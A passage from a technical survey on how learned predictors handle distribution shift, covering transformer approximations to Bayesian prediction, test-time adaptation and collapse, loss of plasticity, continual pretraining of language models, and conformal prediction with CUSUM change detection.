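The transformer trained on two biases didn't follow informed Bayes exactly during the recovery. When the coin changed after 128 tosses, the transformer's average regret at toss 228 was 0.17 bits lower than that of informed Bayes. One possible reason is that keeping an exact tally did little to improve its forecasts in training. Once there are 10 more zeros than ones, informed Bayes forecasts almost exactly 0.2, and the lead of about 77 after 128 tosses gives practically the same forecast. The difference matters only if the coin changes, which never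 happened in training, and a single coin would be extremely unlikely to produce such a sequence by chance. The theory predicts what informed Bayes does on sequences like this, but not how the network will generalise to them.

### Near-optimal on average and poor against an adversary

In the coin experiment, departing from informed Bayes happened to help, but Anand and colleagues found a case in which it did serious harm. They trained a small transformer that reads one round at a time and carries only 64 numbers from each round to the next. In each sequence, one of four predictors was chosen at random to determine the outcomes, and each outcome then had a 20% chance of being reversed. For these sequences, informed Bayes is the same as multiplicative weights with a learning rate of ln 4.

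On new data from the same family, the network had a total regret of 1.51 nats over 500 rounds, compared with 1.39 for multiplicative weights (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The network also remained accurate well beyond the 200 rounds of its longest training sequences. When Anand and colleagues let an adversary choose each outcome after seeing the network's forecast, its regret rose to 47 nats within 500 rounds. With four predictors, multiplicative weights can't have a regret above ln 4, or 1.39 nats, on any sequence.

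Anand and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned the Bayes predictor for its training distribution, which doesn't come with a worst-case guarantee. However, in this experiment the Bayes predictor is multiplicative weights, which does have the guarantee. If the network had matched it on every sequence, the adversary would have achieved nothing, so the network must have matched it only on the kinds of sequence common in training, and the adversary found others. Testing average performance on 500 rounds of random data did not reveal this.

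Training was also unreliable. Anand and colleagues trained the same network from two random starting points, and only one run matched multiplicative weights closely. The other had a regret of 21.5 even on random data.

In the main experiment, each of the four predictors had a fixed accuracy between 30% and 90%. Over 1,000 rounds, the network made 21 fewer mistakes on average than the best single predictor, while multiplicative weights made about 5 more. The network could beat the best predictor because it combined several of them and learned to do the opposite of what bad ones predicted. It stored each predictor's total number of mistakes and gave old mistakes as much weight as recent ones.

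This network also had lower regret than multiplicative weights when the best predictor switched every 10, 25 or 50 rounds. That is weak evidence that it handles change well, because multiplicative weights doesn't discount old results either. The network may have done better because it can use several predictors at once. Fixed share would have been a more informative comparison.

### Large language models

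Feder and Urbanke suggest that their results may extend to language models. If so, a model would adapt to a change within its context as slowly as a predictor that assumes the source never changes. It would also keep performing worse on text unlike its training data, however long the prompt. They haven't tested either prediction on a language model, and their largest network had 26 million parameters.

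Language models may adapt differently, partly because they train on many documents that change topic, speaker and style. Genewein and colleagues' results suggest that such a model could learn to discount an old topic quickly. Changes are also easier to detect in text than in a stream of bits. It takes dozens of tosses to notice a moderate change in a coin's bias, but a switch from English to French is obvious within a few words. Slow adaptation is more likely when the change is subtle and rare in the training text, such as when a source that has been reliable for 50 messages starts making mistakes.

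Nobody can calculate informed Bayes for ordinary text, so researchers can't measure how far a language model is from it, as they can for coins. The log loss argument also applies only to training to predict text. Developers usually train chat models further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, so minimising log loss on a family of sources is no longer the whole objective. Even for small networks, Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss doesn't prove that the network does Bayesian calculations internally.

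Anand and colleagues ran one test on large language models, using DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B, which are both well behind current models. In each of 100 rounds, the model received four experts' predictions, made its own, and then received the outcome. The full history stayed in its context. In one version, the model could also write itself a short note after each round. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes and allowed them to output only their answers and notes.

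Without notes, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as simple rules such as taking a majority vote or following the expert who was right last time. It had all the information needed to work out which expert was best, but it made little use of the earlier rounds. With notes, which it used mostly to count how often each expert had been right, its regret fell considerably. So having the evidence in context was not enough for this model to use it well, at least when it had to answer immediately.

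The experts' accuracy never changed in this test, so the results don't show how quickly either model adapts. If the best expert changed, a model using a note that counts successes since the first round would react slowly, as multiplicative weights does.

Researchers could measure the effect of old evidence directly by changing the source partway through a long prompt, then comparing the model's forecasts with those it makes from a prompt containing only the data since the change. If the shorter prompt gives better forecasts, the old evidence is making the forecasts worse. This comparison doesn't require informed Bayes or access to the model's weights. After a change, users can remove the old evidence by starting a new conversation, or they can state in the prompt when the change happened. Starting a new conversation also removes any old context that is still relevant, so it involves the same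 trade-off as choosing a window.

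## Updating a network's weights during deployment

A network that adapts only from its context loses what it learned when the context ends. To make the adaptation last, operators have to change the network's weights. *Test-time adaptation* does this using only the inputs that arrive during deployment. Continued training also needs the correct answers, or new text for the model to predict. Both can improve performance on the current source but can also damage abilities that developers tested before release.

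### How Tent adapts without labels

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that adapts an image classifier to unlabelled images. It changes only the *normalisation layers*, which standardise the numbers that pass through the network. For each *channel*, meaning one of the features that the network computes, such a layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. An ordinary classifier keeps using the means and standard deviations from its training data. Tent instead does the following for every batch of new images:

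1. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each channel from the batch itself.
2. It classifies the images.
3. It calculates the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the network is confident.
4. It adjusts the scales and shifts slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

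The first step can correct a change that affects all images in the same way. Suppose a channel averages 4 for cats and 2 for dogs in clear weather. Subtracting the training mean of 3 gives +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the network labels positive values as cats. Fog lowers every value by 1.5. Subtracting the old mean now gives −0.5 for cats, so the network labels them as dogs. In a batch with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the new mean is 1.5, and subtracting it gives +1 and −1 again.

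The last step relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. If a network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.7, the entropy is 0.88 bits. At 0.9 it is 0.47 bits, so Tent pushes the prediction towards 0.9 whether or not the animal is a cat. If the true probability is 0.7, this change raises the expected log loss from 0.88 to 1.10 bits. Tent can still improve accuracy because all images share the same scales and shifts, so an adjustment that separates the classes more clearly may also move some misclassified images to the correct side of the boundary.

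Wang and colleagues tested Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise. The error rate was 44.0% with Tent, 49.9% with the first step alone, and 50.2% for a network trained to resist noise. Tent also reduced the error of a classifier that had learned digits from photographs of house numbers and then had to read handwritten ones, from 18.2% to 10.0%. But when the classifier had learned from handwritten digits and had to read house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes a network more confident in its predictions, which is unlikely to help when most of them are wrong.

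### Correlated inputs and collapse

In the ImageNet-C experiments, Wang and colleagues tested Tent on shuffled images and reset the network to its original weights for each type and severity of corruption. Real inputs often arrive in a correlated order. For example, a camera may film cats for an hour and then dogs. In the example above, a batch of cats in fog has a mean of 2.5. Subtracting it gives the cats an average of 0, so the channel no longer helps to identify them. The entropy step may then make the network more confident in whatever it guessed.

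Long runs are also risky because the network trains on its own predictions. If it starts to label too many images as cats, later updates can strengthen that tendency. The entropy objective doesn't prevent this, because labeling every image a cat with probability 1 gives zero entropy, the lowest possible value. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, describes how errors can accumulate this way and cites evidence that training on uncertain predictions can reduce accuracy.

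Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, studied this problem on streams of 7.5 million images. One corruption gradually replaced another, while the difficulty for an unadapted network stayed about the same. They defined *collapse* as an accuracy below that of the unadapted network. The table compares their medium-difficulty streams with an older test a tenth as long, in percentages of correct answers:

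| Method | Shorter test | Long streams |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA is a version of Tent that ignores predictions that are uncertain or similar to its average prediction. EATA also penalises moving the weights far from their original values. RDumb works like ETA but restores the original weights every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images.

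ETA was the second-best method on the shorter test but did far worse than not adapting at all on the long streams, a failure that the shorter test alone would not have revealed. Recalculating the normalisation statistics was safe in both cases because it carries nothing over between batches, so errors cannot build up. With RDumb, errors can build up for only 1,000 batches at a time. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, including several with more elaborate protection against collapse.

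### Whether simple resets still compete

A full reset also deletes useful adaptation, and a fixed interval between resets may be too short or too long. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes ASR, which resets only when necessary. ASR measures how strongly the predictions in each batch concentrate on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its recent average, ASR restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. The greater the excess, the more layers it resets. ASR also pulls the most important weights towards values that the network learned earlier in the stream.

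They added both kinds of reset to ROID, a newer adaptation method that continually mixes the original weights back into the network. The accuracies on Press and colleagues' streams, and on four severe corruptions repeated 20 times, were:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Repeated, 1st pass | Repeated, 20th pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| ROID with fixed full resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
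| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 35.7 | 43.0 |

Fixed resets still helped on the hard streams but slightly reduced accuracy on the others. They also worked poorly when corruptions recurred, because the network had to relearn each one. With ASR, accuracy rose by 7 points between the first and last pass. On a hard stream whose corruptions lasted for random periods, however, fixed resets reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, whereas ASR raised it to 21.6%.

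Fixed resets are no longer the best option, but they remain competitive with some recent methods. On a vision transformer, the 2025 method REM averaged 45.0% across the three difficulty levels, compared with 46.0% for ROID with fixed resets and 47.7% for ROID with ASR. REM beat ASR by more than 4 points on the easy and medium streams, but on the hard ones it scored 11.0%, below the unadapted network's 14.8%. REM would therefore be the better choice for an operator who knew the change would be moderate. ASR's largest gains may be slightly overstated, because Lim and colleagues chose its settings on a small held-out part of the hard streams.

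Correlated labels did little harm in one set of tests, where ROID's accuracy fell only from 48.6% to 48.3% when the classes arrived unevenly over time. A camera that films a single class for an hour would be a more severe test. Without correct labels, nobody can be sure whether 60 predictions of "cat" in a batch of 64 mean that the model has collapsed or that the batch is mostly cats. Lim and colleagues found that some unnecessary resets improved accuracy, so a false alarm may do little harm. To know whether adaptation is working, an operator still needs to label a sample of recent inputs.

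### Losing the ability to learn

Training on correct answers keeps a network from reinforcing its own mistakes, but it can damage the network in two other ways. In *catastrophic forgetting*, the network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In *loss of plasticity*, it becomes worse at learning anything new, so it may fail even if its old skills are no longer needed.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) isolated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to distinguish two classes of image, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The network trained on each task for 250 passes through the data, was tested, and then moved on to a different pair of classes. It never had to remember an earlier pair, and the tasks did not become harder on average, so a lasting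 fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after about 6 million weight updates, they did either only slightly better than a linear classifier or worse than one, depending on the learning rate. Many of their units had become inactive or redundant, and their weights had grown.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues used a larger network and added five classes at a time until there were 100. The network kept training on all earlier classes, so forgetting again could not explain a loss of accuracy. They compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate at first because its earlier training helped, but it fell behind after about 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at the end.

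Penalising large weights prevented much of the decline in the experiment with pairs of classes, but *continual backpropagation* did better. It measures how much each unit contributes to the next layer and occasionally replaces the least useful ones with new random units. A new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it does not immediately affect the network's output. In the 100-class experiment, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the network no longer lost plasticity.

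Loss of plasticity can occur even when the outside world stays the same. A simulated ant learning to walk on a floor with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it failed every time. The data still changed during training because a learner's actions affect the data it receives. The evidence for large language models is weaker. Dohare and colleagues did not test any because the experiments would have cost too much. In their tests on scrambled digits, larger networks lost some plasticity, but less than small ones.

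### Eleven years of web text

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) studied forgetting in language models with 3 billion parameters, using 114 collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first collection and then on equal amounts from each of the later ones, in order. The paper compared this with training a new model from scratch about every two years on all the data available by then.

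The most successful continual method on general web text combined two measures. Half of each update consisted of *replay*, meaning data from earlier months, and the maximum learning rate gradually decreased. The table shows the excess log loss over a model trained from scratch on all months up to July 2024, in nats per token, so lower is better:

| Method | Training tokens (billions) | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
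|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Replay and decreasing learning rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Replay and decreasing learning rate | 220 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 in total | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training only on new data gave the best results on the current month but caused the most forgetting. Replay removed nearly all of the forgetting but made results on current text slightly worse. With 440 billion tokens, continual training with replay matched or beat retraining while using 2.6 times less training in total, partly because a model retrained every two years is often more than a year out of date. The continual model had also trained on more tokens by the end than any single retrained model, which had at most 220 billion. With 220 billion tokens, the continual model was worse in all three columns,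 so for a single model, retraining still gives better results from the same amount of training. Continual training saves money because it keeps building on the same model.

The right amount of replay depended on the subject. Replay helped on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995, because older web pages contained much of the useful material. On the documentation of PyTorch, a library released in 2016, it increased the excess loss on current versions from −0.002 to 0.032. More than half of the old months in the data came after PyTorch's release, but the earlier ones were of no use. No method was best on every test. Averaged over 22 general tasks, the series of retrained models scored 50.6 and the best continual model in the comparison scored 50.1.

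These models showed no obvious loss of plasticity, since the one trained only on new data still predicted current text well after 113 updates. But Li and colleagues did not test for this directly, and their models trained on each month's data in a single short round, compared with 250 passes per task in Dohare and colleagues' experiment. The models also had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results do not show whether replaying web text would preserve a chat model's refusals or writing style.

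### Running copies with different starting dates

Choosing how much old data to use is the same problem as choosing a training window, and no single choice suits every subject. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called AWE that tries several options and follows the one that works best. It is a *black-box* method, meaning it can wrap any network and any update rule without relying on how either works.

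Data arrive in rounds, and the correct answers arrive after each round of predictions. AWE runs several copies of the learner, each of which starts from scratch at a different time. Over 1,024 rounds, some copies run for the whole period, others for 512 rounds, others for 256, and so on down to 2. A second set of copies has staggered starting times. The number of copies in use at any moment grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. After each round, AWE does the following:

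1. It sets aside some of the labelled data and trains every active copy on the rest.
2. It estimates each copy's current accuracy on the data set aside, looking further back in time as long as doing so gives similar results.
3. It makes the next predictions with either the most accurate copy or a weighted combination of all of them, whichever has the higher estimated accuracy.

The second step adapts Mazzetto and Upfal's rule for choosing a window. AWE makes the rule practical for large neural networks by comparing results only for the few networks it has already trained, instead of searching an entire class of predictors.

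Baby and colleagues proved that one of the active copies has trained only on data since the last change and has seen at least a quarter of that data. If the source changed 100 rounds ago, some copy has trained on at least 25 rounds of data, all from the current source. A second theorem limits the loss from choosing the wrong copy. If the source has been constant for r rounds and AWE sets aside m examples per round, its accuracy is within about 1/√(mr) of the best available copy's, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 examples per round, this gap is 0.02 after 25 rounds. Neither theorem guarantees that the best copy is accurate, because that depends on the learner inside the wrapper. The theorems also offer no protection in the first round after an abrupt change, when all the evidence still comes from the old source.

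The experiments used the satellite images, news headlines and scientific preprints from Wild-Time, with five learning methods on each. AWE raised average accuracy in all 15 cases, by 0.13 to 3.24 points. An older black-box method reduced it in 12 of them. The gains are modest for a method that has to train many networks, and part of the improvement may come from combining several networks, which often improves accuracy even when the source doesn't change. Starting new copies should also give some protection against loss of plasticity, although Baby and colleagues did not test this.

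AWE needs much more feedback than Tent. A news site can label headlines by topic soon after publication, but when labels arrive late, as with loan repayments, AWE cannot train its copies on recent data or identify the best copy.

### Language models that update while reading

Each token in a text shows what a model should have predicted from the tokens before it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses this signal to update a small part of a language model's weights as it processes a prompt. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use a similar signal to update one of the existing weight matrices in certain layers, so developers can add the method to a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch.

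Many of these systems change only *fast weights*, which serve as a memory for the current text. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from *slow weights*, which change only during training. If the system clears the fast weights after each document, mistakes cannot accumulate from one user to the next, much as with a reset. However, the model also loses what it learned from the document, a limitation that fast weights share with context.

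Predicting text also provides only narrow feedback, since a model that updates on a document full of errors gets better at predicting those errors. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes TTRL, a method that derives a reward from the model's own sampled answers when correct answers aren't available. Like Tent, TTRL could reinforce the model's mistakes with each update, in this case those shared by most of the sampled answers.

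The timing of updates matters as well as their number. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a 760-million-parameter language model that updated its memory while reading. They divided its layers into four groups and gave each group a different update frequency. All 24 ways of assigning the frequencies used the same total number of updates, but accuracy at finding a piece of information in a long text ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%. Results from one schedule may therefore not apply to another, though these figures come from a single model and task.

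### What an update can undo

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 20 invented facts, one after another. When the training data for each fact repeated the same statement, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases and questions, the figure was 46%.

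How well the model remembered earlier facts depended on the training data for later ones. In a separate experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. When it learned the later ten from repeated statements, it answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When it learned them from varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. A developer therefore cannot protect a fact just by teaching it well, because a later update by someone else may make the model forget it. The model can also retain information about a fact after it stops answering questions about it correctly. Among the facts learned from repeated statements for which the model failed every question, it typically kept 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability. Questions alone may therefore be a poor way to check that a model has lost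 information its developers wanted to delete.

A successful update can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Zhao and colleagues tested separately whether a model learned a new fact, remembered it after further updates, and still gave the same answers to unrelated questions. *LoRA*, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights, passed the first test in all six selected settings and the other two tests in none. ROME, which edits a fact directly in the weights, preserved the new facts in all 13 of its settings but failed the test of unrelated answers in every one. A check made right after an update and limited to the new fact can therefore miss damage. The results are passes and failures against chosen thresholds, so they do not show how serious the damage was.

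*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one set of weights. After an update, a model that used to refuse a dangerous request might comply with it, and the earlier tests would not reveal this. Repeating every test after each update is feasible for a model retrained monthly but not for one that changes with every batch. A system that changes that often can keep a copy of the tested weights, run a smaller set of tests at regular intervals, and return to the copy if the results get worse. Those tests need to cover old tasks and safety behaviour as well as recent inputs, because an update can damage the first two while improving average accuracy on current data.

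## Correcting error rates and detecting change

A developer who wants to keep a model's tested weights can add a separate procedure that modifies its predictions or monitors its errors. The first kind replaces each prediction with a set of possible answers and adjusts the size of the sets until they contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. The second kind raises an alarm when errors become more frequent. Neither makes the model more accurate, but both work with any model, and some of their guarantees hold however the source changes.

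### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand and the target coverage is 90%. The simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each case.
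3. Sort the errors and find the 90th smallest.
4. Report each new forecast plus or minus that amount.

If the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The interval contains the true demand if the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% probability if there are no ties. This holds even for a bad model, but its intervals are wider. For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so the set contains every class with a high enough probability.

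The 90% is an average over all the records the developer might have set aside. For a particular record of 99 errors, the coverage on future cases typically differs from 90% by 2 or 3 points. With 9,999 errors, the difference shrinks to about 0.3 points.

Without exchangeability, the ranks are no longer equally likely. If the errors follow a bell curve and then double in size, the old interval covers only 59% of new cases.

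### Coverage lost when the source drifts

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, gave each past error a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. The new case has a weight of 1 and counts as an infinitely large error, because its true error is unknown. For a 90% target, the width of the interval is the smallest error at which the errors up to that size hold 90% of the total weight. They proved that

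coverage lost ≤ Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the largest change in the probability of any event in the data when old case i and the new case swap places. It is zero for exchangeable data, so the weights don't reduce coverage. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the largest difference between an event's probability under the old case's distribution and its probability under the new case's.

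Suppose the weights shrink by 1% per step into the past. If the distribution changes by at most 0.0001 per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2 × 0.0001/0.01 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If the source instead changed abruptly k steps ago, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

Discounting old errors faster would shorten the recovery, but if the weights shrink by 10% or more per step, the new case alone has more than 10% of the total weight, and every interval is infinitely wide.

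The bound can be small even for data that are far from exchangeable. Suppose a coin's probability of heads alternates between 0.51 and 0.49. A statistician could easily detect the alternation in a long record, but conformal prediction with equal weights loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage. But nobody knows the dᵢ for a real source, so choosing good weights requires some idea of how the source changes.

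Barber and colleagues tested the weights with a more elaborate form of conformal prediction that refits a linear model for each new case. One test used simulated data with two change points. Another used 3,444 records of electricity transferred between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. The results for a 90% target were:

| Method | Simulation: coverage | Simulation: width | Electricity: coverage | Electricity: width |
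|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.5% | 5.99 | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Weighted errors | 88.4% | 6.83 | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Weighted errors and weighted training data | 90.6% | 4.13 | 89.3% | 0.527 |

Weighting the errors restored most of the coverage by widening the intervals. Also training the model mainly on recent data made the intervals narrower than they had been without weights. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity records, the unweighted method's coverage was 89.9%, which confirms that changes over time had caused its loss of coverage.

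### Adjusting after every miss

Weights chosen in advance don't respond to what happens in use. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, used the correct answers that arrive after each prediction to adjust the sets. Their method keeps a working level αₜ and uses the past error that a share 1 − αₜ of past errors do not exceed. If α is the target miss rate and γ is a step size, the update is

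αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set failed to contain the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next set. Each hit raises the level by 0.0005, which narrows the next set. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and the level stays still on average only if the sets miss 10% of the time.

The guarantee holds for every sequence of cases, and its proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the next set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If the level exceeds 1, the next set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −0.005 and 1.005. Starting from 0.1, its total movement after T cases is 0.005 × (0.1T − number of misses), and this can't exceed 0.905 in either direction. Dividing by the step size shows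 that the number of misses differs from 0.1T by at most 181. In general,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The average miss rate is therefore within 0.181 of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.018 after 10,000.

The limit on excess misses is stricter than this formula suggests. The level starts at 0.1 and can fall by only 0.105 before it reaches its minimum, which allows at most 21 misses above the target. The miss rate over the first 1,000 cases is therefore at most 12.1%. The figure of 181 limits how far the number of misses can fall below the target. After 1,000 cases the target is only 100 misses, so this limit rules out nothing.

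Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of share-price volatility, refitting the model to the last 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 shares and showed results for four on which fixed conformal prediction clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year periods, the adaptive method's coverage varied around the 90% target about as much as it would by chance. Coverage moved much further from the target when they did not divide each error by the predicted volatility, because the typical size of the errors then changed more over time.

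### What a correct average allows

The average miss rate can be right even when the misses come in long runs. Suppose a machine stands still for 1,800 steps and the model predicts its output perfectly. The level rises from 0.1 to 1, so the sets become as narrow as possible. If the machine then restarts and every error is larger than any on record, the method can miss about 220 times in a row before the level falls below 0. The miss rate over the whole period is still only 11%.

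The sets can also be useless. Suppose the source changes so much that every new error is larger than any in the record, and the operator never updates the record. Starting from a level of 0.1, the method misses 23 times and then gives an infinitely wide interval. It soon settles into a cycle of nine infinitely wide intervals followed by one that misses, which gives exactly 90% coverage although none of the intervals is informative. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a simpler example, a method that ignores the data and uses the widest possible sets for the first 90% of the time, then sets of zero width. Evaluations of coverage should therefore also report the size of the sets.

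Coverage can differ between groups too. If 90% of a hospital's patients are adults and 10% are children, a miss rate of 5% for adults and 55% for children gives an overall rate of 10%. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends the adaptive update to keep a separate adjustment for each group. A patient who belongs to several groups gets the sum of their adjustments. The paper proves that in every group, the number of misses differs from the target by at most order √T, where T is the total number of cases. This guarantee is weak for small groups, because over a million cases √T is 1,000, which is 10% of the cases in a group of 10,000. In the paper's experiments, the deviations grew much more slowly than the bound.

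Low regret does not fix these problems or even guarantee the right average coverage. Methods for choosing thresholds often minimise *pinball loss*, which increases with a threshold's distance from the true error and penalises thresholds that are too low more than those that are too high. Suppose a forecaster's threshold is always 0.001 below the true error. Its pinball loss is tiny, and its regret against the best fixed threshold may even be negative, but every prediction set misses the true value. Ramalingam and colleagues proved that a stronger condition, low *swap regret*, ensures coverage under mild assumptions. Swap regret is low if replacing every use of one threshold with another would not have reduced the learner's loss by much.

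### Improvements since 2025

A larger step size lets the method react faster to change but makes it less stable. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that choosing the best step size requires knowing how much the source will change. It also describes later methods that guarantee coverage over every local stretch of the stream, which limits long runs of misses.

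A constant step size also has a drawback when the source never changes. Suppose each set has exactly a 10% chance of missing, independently of the others. Over a million cases, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 300. The adaptive update always keeps that number within 181 of the expected 100,000, so it can't keep the chance of a miss at exactly 10%. It has to make misses less likely after a run with more misses than expected and more likely after a run with fewer.

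Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculated how much of this instability is unavoidable. They considered methods whose average miss rate must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every sequence. If the data turn out to be i.i.d., the smallest total deviation from the correct chance of a miss at each step is of order

T^max(1/2, β).

Ordinary conformal prediction has a total deviation of order √T on such data, so the requirement does not increase this rate if β is at most ½. The constant-step update has β = 1, which allows the total deviation to grow in proportion to T. Decreasing the step size over time reduces the total deviation, but for β = ½ it is still of order T^(3/4), which is larger than the optimum.

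Gui and colleagues' own method reaches the optimal rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the next result could push the number of excess misses over the limit. This makes it slow to react after a long stable period. With β = ½ and the smallest constant they allow, the limit after a million cases is 500 excess misses. If the miss rate has been exactly 10% until then, about 550 consecutive misses could occur before the method overrides conformal prediction.

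Some users need a limit on misses that holds at every moment. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) describes a factory that predicts which faults each part has and can correct one omission for every ten parts it inspects, so the number of misses after t parts must never exceed t/10. A method can always meet this limit by listing every possible fault whenever another miss would exceed it, as it must for the first nine parts.

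Liu calculated how much larger the sets have to be on average when the data are i.i.d. and the error distribution is known. Under certain conditions on how set size changes with coverage, the smallest possible total expected increase is of order log T if the final date T is known in advance. If the expected increase has to be limited at every date up to T, the smallest possible total is of order T^(1/3). Both increases are small per case in the long run, so the strict limit adds little to set size on a stable source. The limit on misses holds for any source, but these estimates of set size depend on the data being i.i.d.

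If the source can change in any way, a method can't guarantee both small sets and few misses. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, studied predictions between 0 and 1 and compared the intervals with the shortest fixed interval that achieves the target in hindsight. For exchangeable data, a method can match that interval's length while its miss rate approaches the target. For arbitrary data, a method that never uses intervals more than μ times as long must sometimes exceed the target number of misses by a factor of order

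log(1/w) / log μ,

where w is the shortest length that counts in the comparison. With w = 0.001 and μ = 5, this factor is about 4, ignoring constants. Srinivas also proved that no single method achieves the best possible result for both kinds of data. This doesn't contradict Gui and colleagues' result, because their method may use sets of any size.

Other recent work measures regret in ways that do imply coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) does this with a simplified form of the loss, and its method had the best balance of set size and coverage in its own experiments. These guarantees can be loose. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the expected coverage may fall below the target by up to (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), where M is the number of thresholds to choose from and T is the number of cases. For 100 thresholds and 10,000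 cases, this bound is 25 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for Gibbs and Candès's update.

### CUSUM and detection delay

Adaptive sets can hide a model's decline, because the miss rate stays near 10% while the sets grow. To detect the decline, an operator has to monitor the size of the sets or the errors of the original predictions. The classic tool for monitoring errors is the *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test.

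Suppose a model normally makes errors in 10% of cases and the operator wants to detect a rise to 12%. An error is 1.2 times as likely after the rise as before it, and a correct answer is 0.88/0.90 = 0.978 times as likely. CUSUM adds the natural logarithm of the relevant ratio to a running total S after each case and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + 0.182) after an error,

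Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ − 0.022) after a correct answer.

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Before the change, S falls by 0.0020 per case on average but can't go below zero, so it stays near zero and a long period of good performance doesn't delay the alarm. After the change, S rises by 0.0021 per case on average, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old error distributions, in nats.

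The *average run length* is the average number of cases until a false alarm if nothing changes. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) cites a proof that it is at least eʰ. To allow at most one false alarm per 10,000 cases on average, a threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.21 is therefore high enough. The standard formula for the average delay is

ln(average run length) / divergence = 9.21 / 0.0021 ≈ 4,400 labelled cases.

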